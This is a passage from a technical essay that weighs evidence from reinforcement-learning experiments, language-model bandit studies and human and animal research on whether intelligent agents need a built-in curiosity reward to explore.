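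The view makes testable predictions. Agents that learn from scratch in worlds with rare rewards should fail without a curiosity reward or some substitute, such as milestones or recorded experience. Removing the reward too early should leave them stuck. Once they are knowledgeable and can judge their own methods, removing it should do little harm, even on unfamiliar problems. They should also then stop investigating things they cannot use.

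An agent that became generally capable from a blank start, with only rare task rewards and no substitute for curiosity, would refute the claim that learning needs an innate push. If highly capable agents kept missing useful discoveries after losing the curiosity reward, and did not correct the problem when they had evidence of it, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that the gap later closes. A fair test would need agents that meet Byrnes's conditions. But the view would predict very little if his supporters explained every failure by saying that the agent was not yet intelligent enough.

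Even a successful test would need careful interpretation, because switching off the reward does not erase the habits an agent has learned. The agent might keep exploring for a while out of habit, without having worked out that exploring still serves its goals.

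## Whether trained agents explore without being paid to

The three views imply different behavior in agents rewarded only for doing a task. If planning is enough, and training can teach an agent to act as a good planner would, the agent should explore when the information will help it and stop otherwise. If curiosity has to be built in, the agent should do badly on tasks that require a lot of exploring. If curiosity is needed only early on, the agent should need extra rewards during training and then explore well without them.

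The experiments seem to conflict, partly because "exploration" can refer to what an agent does during training or after it. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes task-exploration, in which a trained agent learns about a new task, from meta-exploration, in which an agent still in training tries out different ways of exploring. An agent might need a bonus to discover a good way of exploring, but not to keep using it.

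### Exploration from task reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts ran the most direct test in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). They used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can later learn a new one by itself. Their agent was Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the value of each possible action from recent actions, observations and rewards. It then took the action with the highest predicted value. It had no curiosity reward and no rule that made it act at random.

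One task was a bandit like those in the earlier examples, with three levers that each had a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and gets a reward of 1/*t* for arriving after *t* steps. The levers or grid stayed the same from one episode to the next, but each episode had a 1 in *n* chance of being the last before a new task began.

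Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to emerge under three conditions. The task must recur, so that information stays useful. The agent must have enough memory to use what it has found. And training must give an action credit for rewards that arrive in later episodes. They weakened these conditions one at a time. In the results, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the task:

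| Agent | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions (30 episodes per task, memory of 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not tested |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same | 0.408 |

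With all three conditions in place, the agent did better on the levers than two standard methods. Thompson sampling, the single-agent form of the posterior sampling that Gwern suggested for fleets of machines, scored 0.614. A method that usually picks the best lever so far and sometimes picks one at random scored 0.499. Both methods are designed for good long-run results, so a learner trained on tasks of about 30 episodes could beat them.

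The agent's reward fell as tasks became shorter, as the value of information would predict, but these scores measure reward, not exploration. If the task changes after every episode, nothing the agent learned can help it, so even a perfect explorer would score about 0; Thompson sampling scored −0.066. An agent that forgets everything would also score about 0, however much it explored. The scores are therefore better evidence of when exploration increases reward than of whether the agent explored.

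The agent's movements on the grid are more direct evidence. In ten trials on one grid, it spent about half of the first three episodes on its starting square and almost never reached the goal. It then moved further from the start, and later it kept mostly to paths that led to the goal. But in some trials the agent never found the goal, and in others it wasted time walking into walls.

Rentschler and Roberts trained the lever agent to care only about the current episode and were surprised that it scored about as well as before. Such an agent has no reason to gather information, because it gives no weight to the later pulls that the information would improve. They suggest that the language model's predictions vary with incidental details of its record, much as if it were drawing at random from the plausible values of each lever, which would make its choices resemble Thompson sampling. As evidence,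 they report that the agent's choices varied widely between trials at first and became more consistent as it gained experience, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of why this happens.

A simpler possibility is also that the agent maximizes only its next reward. Suppose the levers' chances of giving a reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an untried lever has an expected reward of 0.5. As in the earlier example, a success raises a lever's expected reward to 2/3, so the agent stays, and a failure lowers it to 1/3, so the agent switches. Its second pull therefore has an expected reward of 0.583. Always pulling the best of the three levers would average 0.75, so by its second pull the agent has made a third of the possible improvement over random play without choosing a lever to gain information.

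Under either explanation, the lever results do not show that the agent learned to value information. The grid results are better evidence that it did, because giving the agent credit for later episodes raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670, a difference well outside the margins of error.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on recordings of random play instead of its own play. They also filled its memory with random play before each test. Random play tries every lever often and sometimes reaches the goal of a small grid, so the recordings already contained the discoveries from which the agent could learn the value of exploring. But random play would hardly ever open the lock that requires 20 correct presses in a row, so an agent trained on recordings of it would have no reason to explore the lock. The experiment shows that task reward can be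 enough to produce an agent that explores, provided that something else has already done the exploring needed to train it.

### When training needs a bonus

Zintgraf and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the agent has to gather its own training data. In one of their tasks, a treasure is hidden on a circle. The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing is the better plan, but each step on the mountain carries an extra penalty. Agents trained with existing meta-reinforcement learning methods, which used no bonuses, always learned to walk around the circle. With two bonuses added during training, the agent learned to climb the mountain in all ten runs.

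They called their method HyperX. During training, the agent's reward at each step is

$$r = R + \lambda_h \,\lVert f(s,b)-g(s,b)\rVert^2 + \lambda_e\, r^{\text{error}}$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $s$ is the agent's physical state and $b$ is its belief about which task it faces. The middle term uses random network distillation, a common way to measure novelty. The network $g$ has random settings that never change, and the network $f$ learns to copy its outputs. The copy is poor for inputs that the agent has rarely met, so the difference between the two is large when a combination of place and belief is new. The last term rewards the agent for going where its model makes wrong predictions. The designers reduce both weights, $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$, as training goes on, so that the finished agent works only for the task reward.

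Another task shows why the novelty bonus has to include the agent's beliefs. A grid has three rooms and three hidden goals worth 1, 10 and 100. Each goal becomes available only after the agent has found the one before it, and the goal worth 100 is in the middle room, where the agent starts. Without a bonus, the agent found the goal worth 1 and stayed there. With a bonus for new places, it went on to the goal worth 10 and stayed there, because the middle room was no longer new. Only the HyperX agent went back, because its bonus also took its beliefs into account, and being in the middle room after finding the second goal was a new combination of place and belief.

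The most revealing test used a simulated running robot that had to work out whether its task was to run forward or backward. It received no useful reward until it was more than 5 units from its start. The best plan was to run far enough in one direction to find out, then turn around if it was wrong. Six existing methods without bonuses had average returns between −1.1 and −0.1, while HyperX, which uses them, averaged about 820.

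Zintgraf and colleagues then gave an agent the right beliefs at every moment: even odds on the two directions until it saw a reward, and certainty afterwards. Its average return was −3.0 without a bonus, 639 with a bonus for new places, and 824 with a bonus for new combinations of place and belief.

This agent had correct beliefs but couldn't plan with them. It learned what to do by trial and error, and it never strayed far enough from the start to receive a reward to learn from. A planner that knew the rules of the task could have worked out the right strategy before taking a step. The result counts against relying on trial and error to produce good explorers, but not against the Bayes-adaptive planner of the earlier examples.

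HyperX fits the third view well. Its agents needed the bonuses during training to become good explorers, and they still explored well after the bonuses were removed. For example, a trained agent controlling a four-legged robot sometimes searched for a hidden goal in a widening spiral, as an efficient planner might. But some tasks with rare rewards need no bonus even in training. Zintgraf and colleagues found that an existing method could solve two such tasks from earlier research.

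Simpler agents also need bonuses in some tasks and not in others. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents on five small maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and reward. On a map that required finding a key and opening a door, eight of the ten agents with no bonus learned the task, and all ten learned it with a visit-count bonus. On a larger version of the map, no agent without a bonus succeeded. The count bonus worked in four of ten runs, or six with a correction meant to stop the bonus from changing which behaviour is best. Two other bonuses, one based on prediction error and one on varied actions, never worked on the larger map.

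Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose the weight of each bonus separately for each map, but on a map with four connected rooms, nearly every kind of bonus still lowered the average reward, probably by distracting the agents from the goal. A designer who doesn't know in advance how hard a task is to explore therefore takes a risk whether or not they add a bonus.

### Games with rare rewards

*Montezuma's Revenge*, the labyrinth game in which the planner MuZero scored zero, has long been the standard test of whether an agent can succeed without curiosity. An agent needs about 70 correct decisions to reach the first key. The average scores below come from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026). The agents had different amounts of training and played under somewhat different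 rules, so only large differences between their scores are informative.

| Player | How it explores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and IQN | Random variation | 0 |
| Rainbow | Random variation | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Random variation | 1,829 |
| Wayfarer | Skills trained on their own rewards | 4,187 |
| Human | | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity reward | 8,152 |
| MEME | Curiosity reward | 9,429 |
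| BYOL-Hindsight | Curiosity reward | about 14,500 |
| Go-Explore | Search from saved positions | 43,791 |
| GowU | Search from saved positions, guided by novelty | 196,312 |

The agents with an intrinsic reward for novelty did several times better than DreamerV3, and better measures of curiosity still speed up learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that an agent rewarded for learning progress began to do reasonably well within 20 million steps, while one using random network distillation needed 50 million.

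The two newest systems in the table are harder to place. Lintunen and Machado built Wayfarer, a model-free agent whose main network learns only from the game's score. It can choose basic actions, such as moving left, or one of ten skills that it develops as it plays. A second network trains the skills. Each one earns a reward for raising or lowering a feature of the agent's situation that usually changes slowly:

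$$r = \pm\big[u(x_{t+n})-u(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, and $u$ is the value of the slow feature. Such a feature might distinguish one side of a room from the other, so a skill that changes it moves the agent a long way. In another game, *Private Eye*, a single skill led the agent, within the first 6 per cent of training, to a gun that would otherwise take about 600 correct decisions to reach. Across ten hard games, the skills multiplied the median score by about 2.5 halfway through training.

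Like curiosity rewards, the skills' rewards get the agent to places that random actions would rarely reach, but the agent receives them for moving in a certain direction even when it has been there many times. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the main network strongly favored skills soon after it discovered a new room and turned to basic actions as the room became familiar. It learned when to use the skills with only the game's score as its reward.

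GowU, the system that Mhammedi and Cohan built, goes further and gives no agent a reward for novelty. It runs many copies of the game at once, each taking random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the most points. If several are tied, which happens often because points are rare in these games, it uses the one in the least familiar place. A separate agent then learns to play from the best runs. It starts near the end of a run, learns to finish from there for the game's ordinary points, and gradually moves its starting position back to the beginning.

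Wayfarer and DreamerV3 both failed to score in *Pitfall*, while GowU's agents averaged 101,972 points, far more than the curiosity-driven agents. But when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the preference for unfamiliar places, the search failed.

This result separates measuring novelty from rewarding it. The search needed a measure of novelty to choose where to look, but the agent that learned to play the game received only the game's points as reward. The method must be able to return the world to an earlier position. This is easy in a simulator but not always possible for a physical robot, which cannot undo breaking a vase, for example.

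### Agents that learn a model of the world

Most of these agents do not plan in the sense that defenders of pure planning mean, but the Dreamer agents come closer. DreamerV3 has no curiosity reward and improves its behaviour through imagined runs of 16 steps inside its learned model. The model's parameters stay fixed during each run, so DreamerV3 cannot plan for how its own learning would change the model. Its low scores in games with rare rewards, like MuZero's failure, are therefore weak evidence against planners that can account for their own learning.

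DreamerV3 learns a great deal that its task does not require, because its model has to reconstruct whatever the agent observes, whether or not it matters for reward. Hafner and colleagues tested the agent without this kind of learning and found that performance depended on it more than on learning to predict rewards. Designers can thus build an agent that learns from everything it happens to see without giving it any motive to see more.

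Its successor, Dreamer 4, also has no curiosity reward. While it practises inside its model, it learns from predicted task rewards and is penalised for departing too far from the behaviour it learned from recordings of people. If anything, the penalty discourages novelty. It makes sense for an agent that cannot check its model against the real game, because the model is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar actions.

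Researchers who want a Dreamer agent to explore usually add a reward. *DreamerV3-XP* describes an earlier method, Plan2Explore, that rewards the agent for going where the predictions of several models differ, and adds a similar reward to DreamerV3. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) follows the Plan2Explore recipe with DreamerV3 as a common base to compare different rewards fairly. The reward in these agents applies to imagined runs, so the agent can plan a route to information several steps away.

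Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, came close to testing the claim that a curiosity reward can be temporary. They trained a planner based on MuZero in Crafter, a simple survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making tools. For 150 million steps the agent received only a novelty reward. They then removed that reward and trained it for another million steps on the task alone. They compared it with a model-free version of the agent and with a planner that started from scratch:

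| Curiosity stage | Task stage | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Planner | 16.4 |
| Planner | Model-free | 8.8 |
| Model-free | Planner | 6.2 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 |
| None | Planner | 4.4 |

The score gives more weight to harder achievements, and human experts score about 50. Early curiosity helped the planner greatly, and the benefit lasted after the curiosity reward ended. The agents that did not plan in both stages gained much less, so planning and curiosity seem to have complemented each other here.

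The comparison with the planner that started from scratch favors the curious agent, which had 150 times as much extra experience. DreamerV3, with a million steps of task training and no curiosity stage, scored 14.5, within the margin of error of the best result. So a better learning method raised the score about as much as a long period of curiosity. Walker and colleagues also measured how well the agent did its task, not how much it explored after the curiosity reward was removed, so its success may come more from what it already knew than from continued exploration.

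A learned model can also change what a curiosity reward encourages. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment (how much control an agent has over what happens next). They tested two agents in a grid with deadly lava and patches of ice on which the agents slipped unpredictably. One agent was given a description of each square, while the other, a DreamerV3 agent, had to learn its own from images.

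With the ready-made description, the agent that sought information explored most thoroughly but often died, because it kept returning to the ice and slipping into the lava. The agent that sought control never left the area where it started. Adding the two rewards gave the best balance between discoveries and deaths.

The Dreamer agents had new problems. The one that sought novelty went back and forth between a few squares because its description of them kept changing slightly as its model learned, so they continued to count as new. The one that sought information kept watching walls that moved at random, although a reward for information gain is supposed to prevent this. This probably happened because of how Mantiuk and colleagues had to measure information gain. They compared the model's prediction of what it would see with its conclusion after looking. These can differ every time a wall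 moves at random, even if the model has nothing left to learn about the walls, just as an observer's belief about how a coin landed changes after every toss.

The Dreamer agents were later tested on new maps with only a task reward. Those trained on novelty or information did better in predictable worlds, while those trained on control did better in unpredictable ones. Agents trained on both information and control generally did at least as well as the others. These results show that building curiosity into an agent with a learned model may produce something other than curiosity about the world, but they do not settle whether a planner needs curiosity.

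### Language models as agents

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, including textbook methods of exploration. If planning is enough for a knowledgeable agent, they should explore well without special rewards. Most evidence from 2025 suggests they did not. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) describes earlier results on simple tasks as mixed, so it tests exploration and exploitation separately.

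*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) identifies three common faults in language models. The models were greedy, settling too early on whatever had worked so far. They had a frequency bias, tending to repeat actions that already appeared often in their record. They also had a knowing-doing gap, meaning they could work out the right action but fail to take it. When the researchers gave them enough information, the models acted almost optimally, so they had much more difficulty collecting information than using it.

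The case for planning assumes that a planner acts on its estimates without any further motive, so the gap between knowing and doing is a difficulty for it. Soares could fairly reply that a model with this gap is not yet a capable planner, but that would still mean that knowing how to explore does not by itself make an agent explore.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that gave a model only a broad goal with prompts that told it to explore. Instructions could get models to explore, but they still had trouble when the levers' chances of giving a reward differed by only 0.2. This is partly because the task itself is hard. An agent needs about 50 pulls of each lever to tell a 40 per cent chance of reward from a 60 per cent chance at the usual level of statistical confidence.

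Studies of further training seem to disagree about whether it makes models explore more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, reinforcement learning on the models' written reasoning made them less greedy and improved their results, although standard bandit algorithms still did better. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Some of the models were rewarded for copying an algorithm that rates unfamiliar levers optimistically. The training raised the models' scores, but the researchers examined their choices and traced the improvement to more sophisticated ways of exploiting what the models already knew.

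Both results are possible because a greedy agent can score well. The earlier agent, which considers only its next pull and has three levers with evenly spread chances of success, leaves a lever only once its failures outnumber its successes. About 31 per cent of the time, it stays with its first lever forever and gets a high average reward of 0.81 per pull. But in about a third of those cases, one of the other two levers has a higher chance of success, and the agent never tries it. Training that rewards only average results creates little pressure to correct this, especially if the training runs are short.

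This also helps explain why Rentschler and Roberts got better results with a small language model than the other studies would suggest. Their recordings of random play included every lever, good or bad. A language model that learns from its own choices gets evidence mostly about the choices it already favours. Bonuses can counteract this, as they may have done in the *CURIO* experiments.

Designers can also have an algorithm, rather than the language model, determine how an agent explores. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), language models use their knowledge of the world to carry out the separate steps of posterior sampling, an algorithm known to explore well. This system needs no curiosity reward, but it doesn't show that a language model would choose to explore, because the designers made that choice when they picked the algorithm.

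The models tested in the 2025 studies have since been replaced by newer ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more recent study found a problem that extra knowledge may not fix. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the actions in a bandit task names that suggested how good each action was. Language models then explored less, and they did better when the names matched the actual rewards but much worse when the names were misleading.

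Exploring less is sensible if names are usually reliable, since a planner with good prior knowledge has less to find out. A diner who sees "burnt toast" on a menu can reject it without tasting it. The mistake is to trust the name so much that no test seems worthwhile, as a Bayesian planner does when its prior is confident but wrong. Austin and colleagues argue that such biases are unavoidable in models trained on word co-occurrence. That may be too strong, because a model could learn that labels sometimes mislead, and check them when checking takes little effort.

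## What human and animal curiosity shows

Humans are the clearest example of a general intelligence that nobody designed. If people explore because they find learning rewarding in itself, that is some reason to think a capable machine would need a curiosity reward too. To test whether learning is rewarding in itself, psychologists and neuroscientists have offered people and several other species information they could not use and observed whether they gave up something else to get it.

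### Paying for news that changes nothing

In an early experiment, macaques chose one of three coloured targets by looking at it and then received a large or a small drink of water. One target always led to a symbol that revealed which drink was coming, one did so half the time, and one never did. This information did not change the drink. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* reports that the monkeys strongly preferred the target that always gave advance information and least liked the one that never did.

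Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, measured how much 565 people and four monkeys valued advance news of a reward. On each trial, people chose between two offers, each showing four stacks of coins, one of which the computer would pay out at random. If they chose an offer in one colour, they learned straight away which stack it would be. If they chose the other colour, they did not. The instructions made clear that the news could not affect the payment. People still chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time, and on average they were willing to give up 1 cent for it, or 17 per cent of what a typical offer was worth. The monkeys worked for juice, and one of them gave up a similar share. They did not need the news to get ready to drink, because every trial revealed the outcome shortly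 before the juice arrived.

People and monkeys paid to remove uncertainty about offers, but their preferences differed from those of an agent rewarded for information gain. Suppose one offer pays 2 or 10 cents with equal chances, and another pays 2, 6 or 10 cents with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. Learning the outcome of the first offer yields 0.69 nats of information, and learning that of the second yields 1.04, so the agent would pay more for news about the second. People and monkeys placed more value on news about offers like the first, where the payment typically falls further from its average.

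The subjects cared how much was at stake for them, as a planner would, but they also valued news they could not act on. This may be because the brain relies on a rule of thumb that approximates the value of information, since news about large stakes is usually worth having.

People paid 1.06 cents for news about uncertain payments, but they also paid 0.72 cents for "news" of payments that were already certain. Only about a third of the price seems to have been for reducing uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted to see confirmation that the money was theirs. Answers to a questionnaire gave them little reason to think that participants had misunderstood the colours.

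*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a rival explanation, in which animals enjoy looking forward to a reward and good news lets them start sooner. Three of the monkeys did value news more the longer it came before the outcome, and 210 people in a separate test preferred early news to late news on average. If so, animals seek information for the pleasant feeling it brings, and the experiments are weaker evidence that learning is rewarding in itself. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues reply that theories of this type usually link a preference for news to a preference for risk. In their data, the people mostly avoided risk and the monkeys mostly sought it, yet both valued news more when the outcome was more uncertain.

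### Magic tricks and electric shocks

Facts that don't predict a reward make a cleaner test, because people can't want them for the pleasure of anticipating one. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed people short films of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solution. A wheel of fortune then displayed the chance of winning a gamble, from about 17 to 83 per cent. People who gambled might learn the secret after the experiment if they won, and expected an electric shock if they lost. The researchers had already demonstrated the strength of the shock to them. In other trials the prize was food, and the participants had fasted beforehand.

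In the first experiment, with 32 people, higher curiosity made people more likely to gamble whatever the risk, and curiosity predicted choices about as strongly as desire for the food did. A second experiment, with 29 people, tested whether curiosity merely made them too optimistic about the wheel, but their estimates of the odds did not depend on how curious they were. Another 61 people gambled inside a brain scanner, half of them for the answers to trivia questions instead of for magic tricks. Curiosity again predicted their choices, although hunger had a stronger effect.

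*Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people waiting in a room found pens that sometimes gave a mild shock when clicked. Red stickers marked pens that always gave a shock, green stickers marked pens that never did, and yellow stickers marked pens that might do either. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones together, although they could learn only whether a particular pen would hurt. Planning makes this curiosity harder to explain than curiosity about the secret of a trick, which might be useful at a party. *The seductive lure of curiosity*, a review by FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, reports that people also ask for information that makes them feel worse, which a love of pleasant anticipation would not explain.

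Other animals behave similarly. Nagel cites rats that had gone 24 hours without food and, once back in their cages, explored fresh bedding before eating the food in plain view. Rats will also cross an electrified floor to reach a new area when neither hungry nor thirsty. Octopuses touch clams more when hungry but handle plastic toys just as eagerly when full, which suggests that their interest in toys does not depend on hunger.

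Exploring new bedding could still be useful to a rat in the wild, where the bedding might hide a predator, but the experiments make it unlikely that the rat works this out each time. Nagel also reports the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's argument that play and exploration appear too early in life for animals to have learned them by association with food or other basic needs. If Berlyne is right, at least part of the motive is inborn.

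### Wandering among new pictures

Paying for a fact takes a single choice, but most real exploration takes many steps. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore built a maze out of pictures. Participants saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three disks to move to another. The maze had 61 pictures, including three prizes worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each participant had to find a prize five times. A path of six pictures led to the prizes, and wrong turns led to traps. Partway along the path, one disk led to a region of 50 pictures that followed each other at random, like channels on a television with a remote control. From every picture there, one of the three disks led back out.

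In practice everyone found the same prize all five times, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. That prize was worth 2 francs to 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs to 19 and 4 francs to 17. After finding it, people with the 2-franc prize had a good reason to keep looking, but people with the 4-franc prize had none.

People searched longer when their prize was worth less, as a planner would. But the 2-franc group searched the random region just as long in the last round as in earlier ones, and some of the 4-franc group kept visiting it too. They were not simply lost, since 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly when the researchers later asked them to draw a map.

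Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four kinds of simulated agent, all combining planning with habit, to people's choices. Three had a curiosity reward, one for novelty, one for information gain and one for surprise. The fourth had no curiosity reward but began with optimistic expectations about untried actions. The novelty-seeking agent fitted best in all three groups, followed by the one that sought information gain. By the last round, the novelty-seeking agent predicted more than 60 per cent of people's choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

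This is good evidence that people are drawn to novelty even where it doesn't help them, but not a direct test against a Bayes-adaptive planner. In a supplement, Modirshanechi and colleagues explain that the fourth agent's optimism resembles an approximately Bayes-optimal bonus that fades with experience, so the agent is only a stand-in for such a planner. Someone who trusted the instructions could also reasonably search a long time for the better prizes. The 4-franc group therefore provides stronger evidence, although these people lost only time by wandering. The researchers describe their model, which has about 30 adjustable settings, as a summary of the data and do not claim that it is how people think.

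An earlier experiment from the same research group suggests why people might need such a drive. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) found that people in a complex, changing environment rarely followed an explicit plan and acted mostly out of habit. Novelty-seeking again explained their exploration best. But *Novelty is not surprise* acknowledges that the drive may depend on the task, since people who had to draw the most accurate map might do better to seek out whatever they were least sure of.

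### Where the brain values information

If curiosity were an innate reward, one might expect to find it in the parts of the brain that the genome specifies in advance. Byrnes places innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Most studies of curiosity link it to the brain's general reward system, which only partly overlaps with those regions.

In the experiment with magic tricks, the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, was more active when people saw a trick or trivia question whose answer they then gambled to learn. The dorsal striatum became active as well when they decided whether to gamble. Food produced much the same pattern. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports that people gave unfamiliar pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones, and that this bonus was also associated with activity in the ventral striatum. Lau and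 colleagues caution that the striatum has functions besides reward, and that their evidence for the sequence from ventral to dorsal striatum is correlational.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded 375 cells in two monkeys' lateral habenula, a small structure that even the most primitive living vertebrates have. Many of these cells combined the value of the juice and the value of the news into a single signal, firing less for better offers. The researchers then passed a weak current through the habenula while a monkey looked at the second of two offers. This made both monkeys less likely to choose that offer, as if it contained 0.164 millilitres less juice for one and 0.036 millilitres less for the other.

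The habenula is evolutionarily old, but the value an animal places on information could still be learned. *Electrical Stimulation of the Primate Lateral Habenula Suppresses Saccadic Eye Movement* describes the habenula as a relay that carries information from the forebrain to the midbrain, and its cells respond to learned cues for reward as well as to rewards themselves. An animal could learn from experience that information is usually worth having, and its habenula could pass that learned value on to the midbrain.

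A planner would also have to value information and juice in the same units to compare them. Both views therefore predict a shared signal, so the signal's location doesn't favour a curiosity reward, but the uselessness of the news does. Scanning people while they seek both useful and useless information would be more informative. The Donders Institute's *If curiosity killed the cat, did satisfaction bring it back?* describes such a study. Its researchers expected useful information to engage planning areas in the prefrontal cortex and idle curiosity to engage the striatum.

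Curiosity also affects memory. According to *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, people remember the answer to a question better if they were curious about it, and they also remember unrelated things they happened to see while waiting for the answer. Curiosity may therefore help people acquire knowledge that has no foreseeable use.

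### Exploring more when more choices remain

People also explore in ways that a simple curiosity reward would not produce. In the earlier example, trying the unknown lever was worthwhile only if enough pulls remained to use the result. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task, published in 2014, to test whether people consider how many choices they have left.

The task uses two slot machines that give different numbers of points on average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, so a person sees either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The person then has either one free choice or six. The evidence before the first free choice is the same whether the person has one or six, so a fixed reward for information would make the less familiar machine equally attractive in both cases. A planner would find it more attractive with six choices.

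People chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left, so they valued information at least partly for its use in later choices. Their choices also became more random in the longer games. Random choice lets people explore with little computation, though a perfect planner would not need it. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes human exploration as a mixture of goal-directed and random choices. Its simulated active-inference agents value information for its own sake, so without further adjustment they would still seek it on the last choice.

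In a later version of the horizon task, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area at the very front of the cortex. People then explored less for information, while their random exploration stayed about the same. This suggests that the two kinds of exploration depend on different processes, and that the goal-directed kind relies on a part of the brain involved in planning.

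The horizon task doesn't rule out a curiosity reward, since people could have one and still adjust their exploration to the number of choices left. The task is also very simple, and Modirshanechi and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how reliable such short tasks are and how much they reveal about exploration in the real world. People may plan their exploration when only a few choices lie ahead and fall back on novelty when there are too many possibilities.

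### Practising without an inner reward

Psychologists often treat the wish to improve as another intrinsic motive. Xiang and Gershman (2025), in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, argue that planning could explain it instead. Their simulated learner is rewarded only through tasks, but it includes its own competence in the state it plans over, much as a Bayes-adaptive planner includes its beliefs.

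At each step, the learner picks a task of difficulty $d$ and an effort $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With competence $c$, it expects

$$r = d\,P - \alpha \epsilon, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-k(c\,\epsilon-d)]}$$

where $P$ is its chance of success, $\alpha$ is the cost of effort and $k$ controls how much luck matters. Its competence then rises to

$$c' = c + \beta \epsilon \exp\!\left[-\frac{(c-d)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

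where $\beta$ is the speed of learning and $\sigma$ determines how far a task can be from the learner's level and still teach it something.

With Xiang and Gershman's settings and a competence of 10, a task of difficulty 8.5 has an expected reward of 7.9 and adds 0.65 to competence. A task of difficulty 10 has an expected reward of 4.8 but adds 2 to competence. A short-sighted learner takes the easier task. The planner takes the harder one, because the extra competence makes up for the lost reward in about three steps. The planner practises for the same reason the lever agent tries lever B.

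This planner reproduced four patterns from research on education, including slower learning when pupils' tasks are always too easy or too hard. But a second learner that received an added reward for each gain in competence also reproduced them. To distinguish the two learners, Xiang and Gershman simulated a prize of 100 for any task above a certain difficulty and nothing for easier tasks.

If the threshold is 15, a competence of 18 gives the planner a success rate of 99.8 per cent, so it would gain almost nothing from further practice and stops. The learner with the added reward keeps practising. If the threshold is 50, the planner needs about twenty steps of unrewarded practice to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 100 twenty steps away is worth about 12 now, and the planner practises. With a discount factor of 0.5, the prize is worth about 0.0001, less than the effort of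 a single step, and the planner doesn't start.

Xiang and Gershman compare the planner's stopping with a field experiment in which students who received a one-time award for perfect attendance attended less the following month. The comparison is loose because attendance is not a skill, and students may have taken the award as a sign that they were already doing more than the school expected. The contrast between the two learners depends on the size of the added reward, which Xiang and Gershman multiplied by the largest possible task reward. They report that without this scaling, the two learners would have behaved almost identically in the main simulations unless improvement was the second learner's only reward.

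These results come from simulations of gaining competence, not information. The planner already has exact information about its own skill and the effects of practice, so it has nothing to find out. Still, the results show that planning alone can produce behaviour that looks like an inner drive. They also suggest that researchers could tell the two apart in people by giving them a goal that needs only limited knowledge and seeing whether they stop learning once they have it.

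### No single best curiosity reward

If evolution did build in a curiosity reward, the best one would have depended on where an animal lived. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six such rewards in simulated worlds of 100 states, laid out as rooms joined by corridors. Some worlds had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, others had a room with exits to everywhere, and others had a room where actions had random results.

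Agents that sought novelty spread their visits most evenly. Agents that sought information gain were generally best at discovering every state and learning an accurate map. But in worlds with a room that was hard to leave, novelty-seekers discovered new states faster, because information-seekers kept trying untested actions that returned them to the room. Novelty-seeking was one of the best ways to discover states in a world with a single long corridor, but one of the worst when that world was changed to a branching tree.

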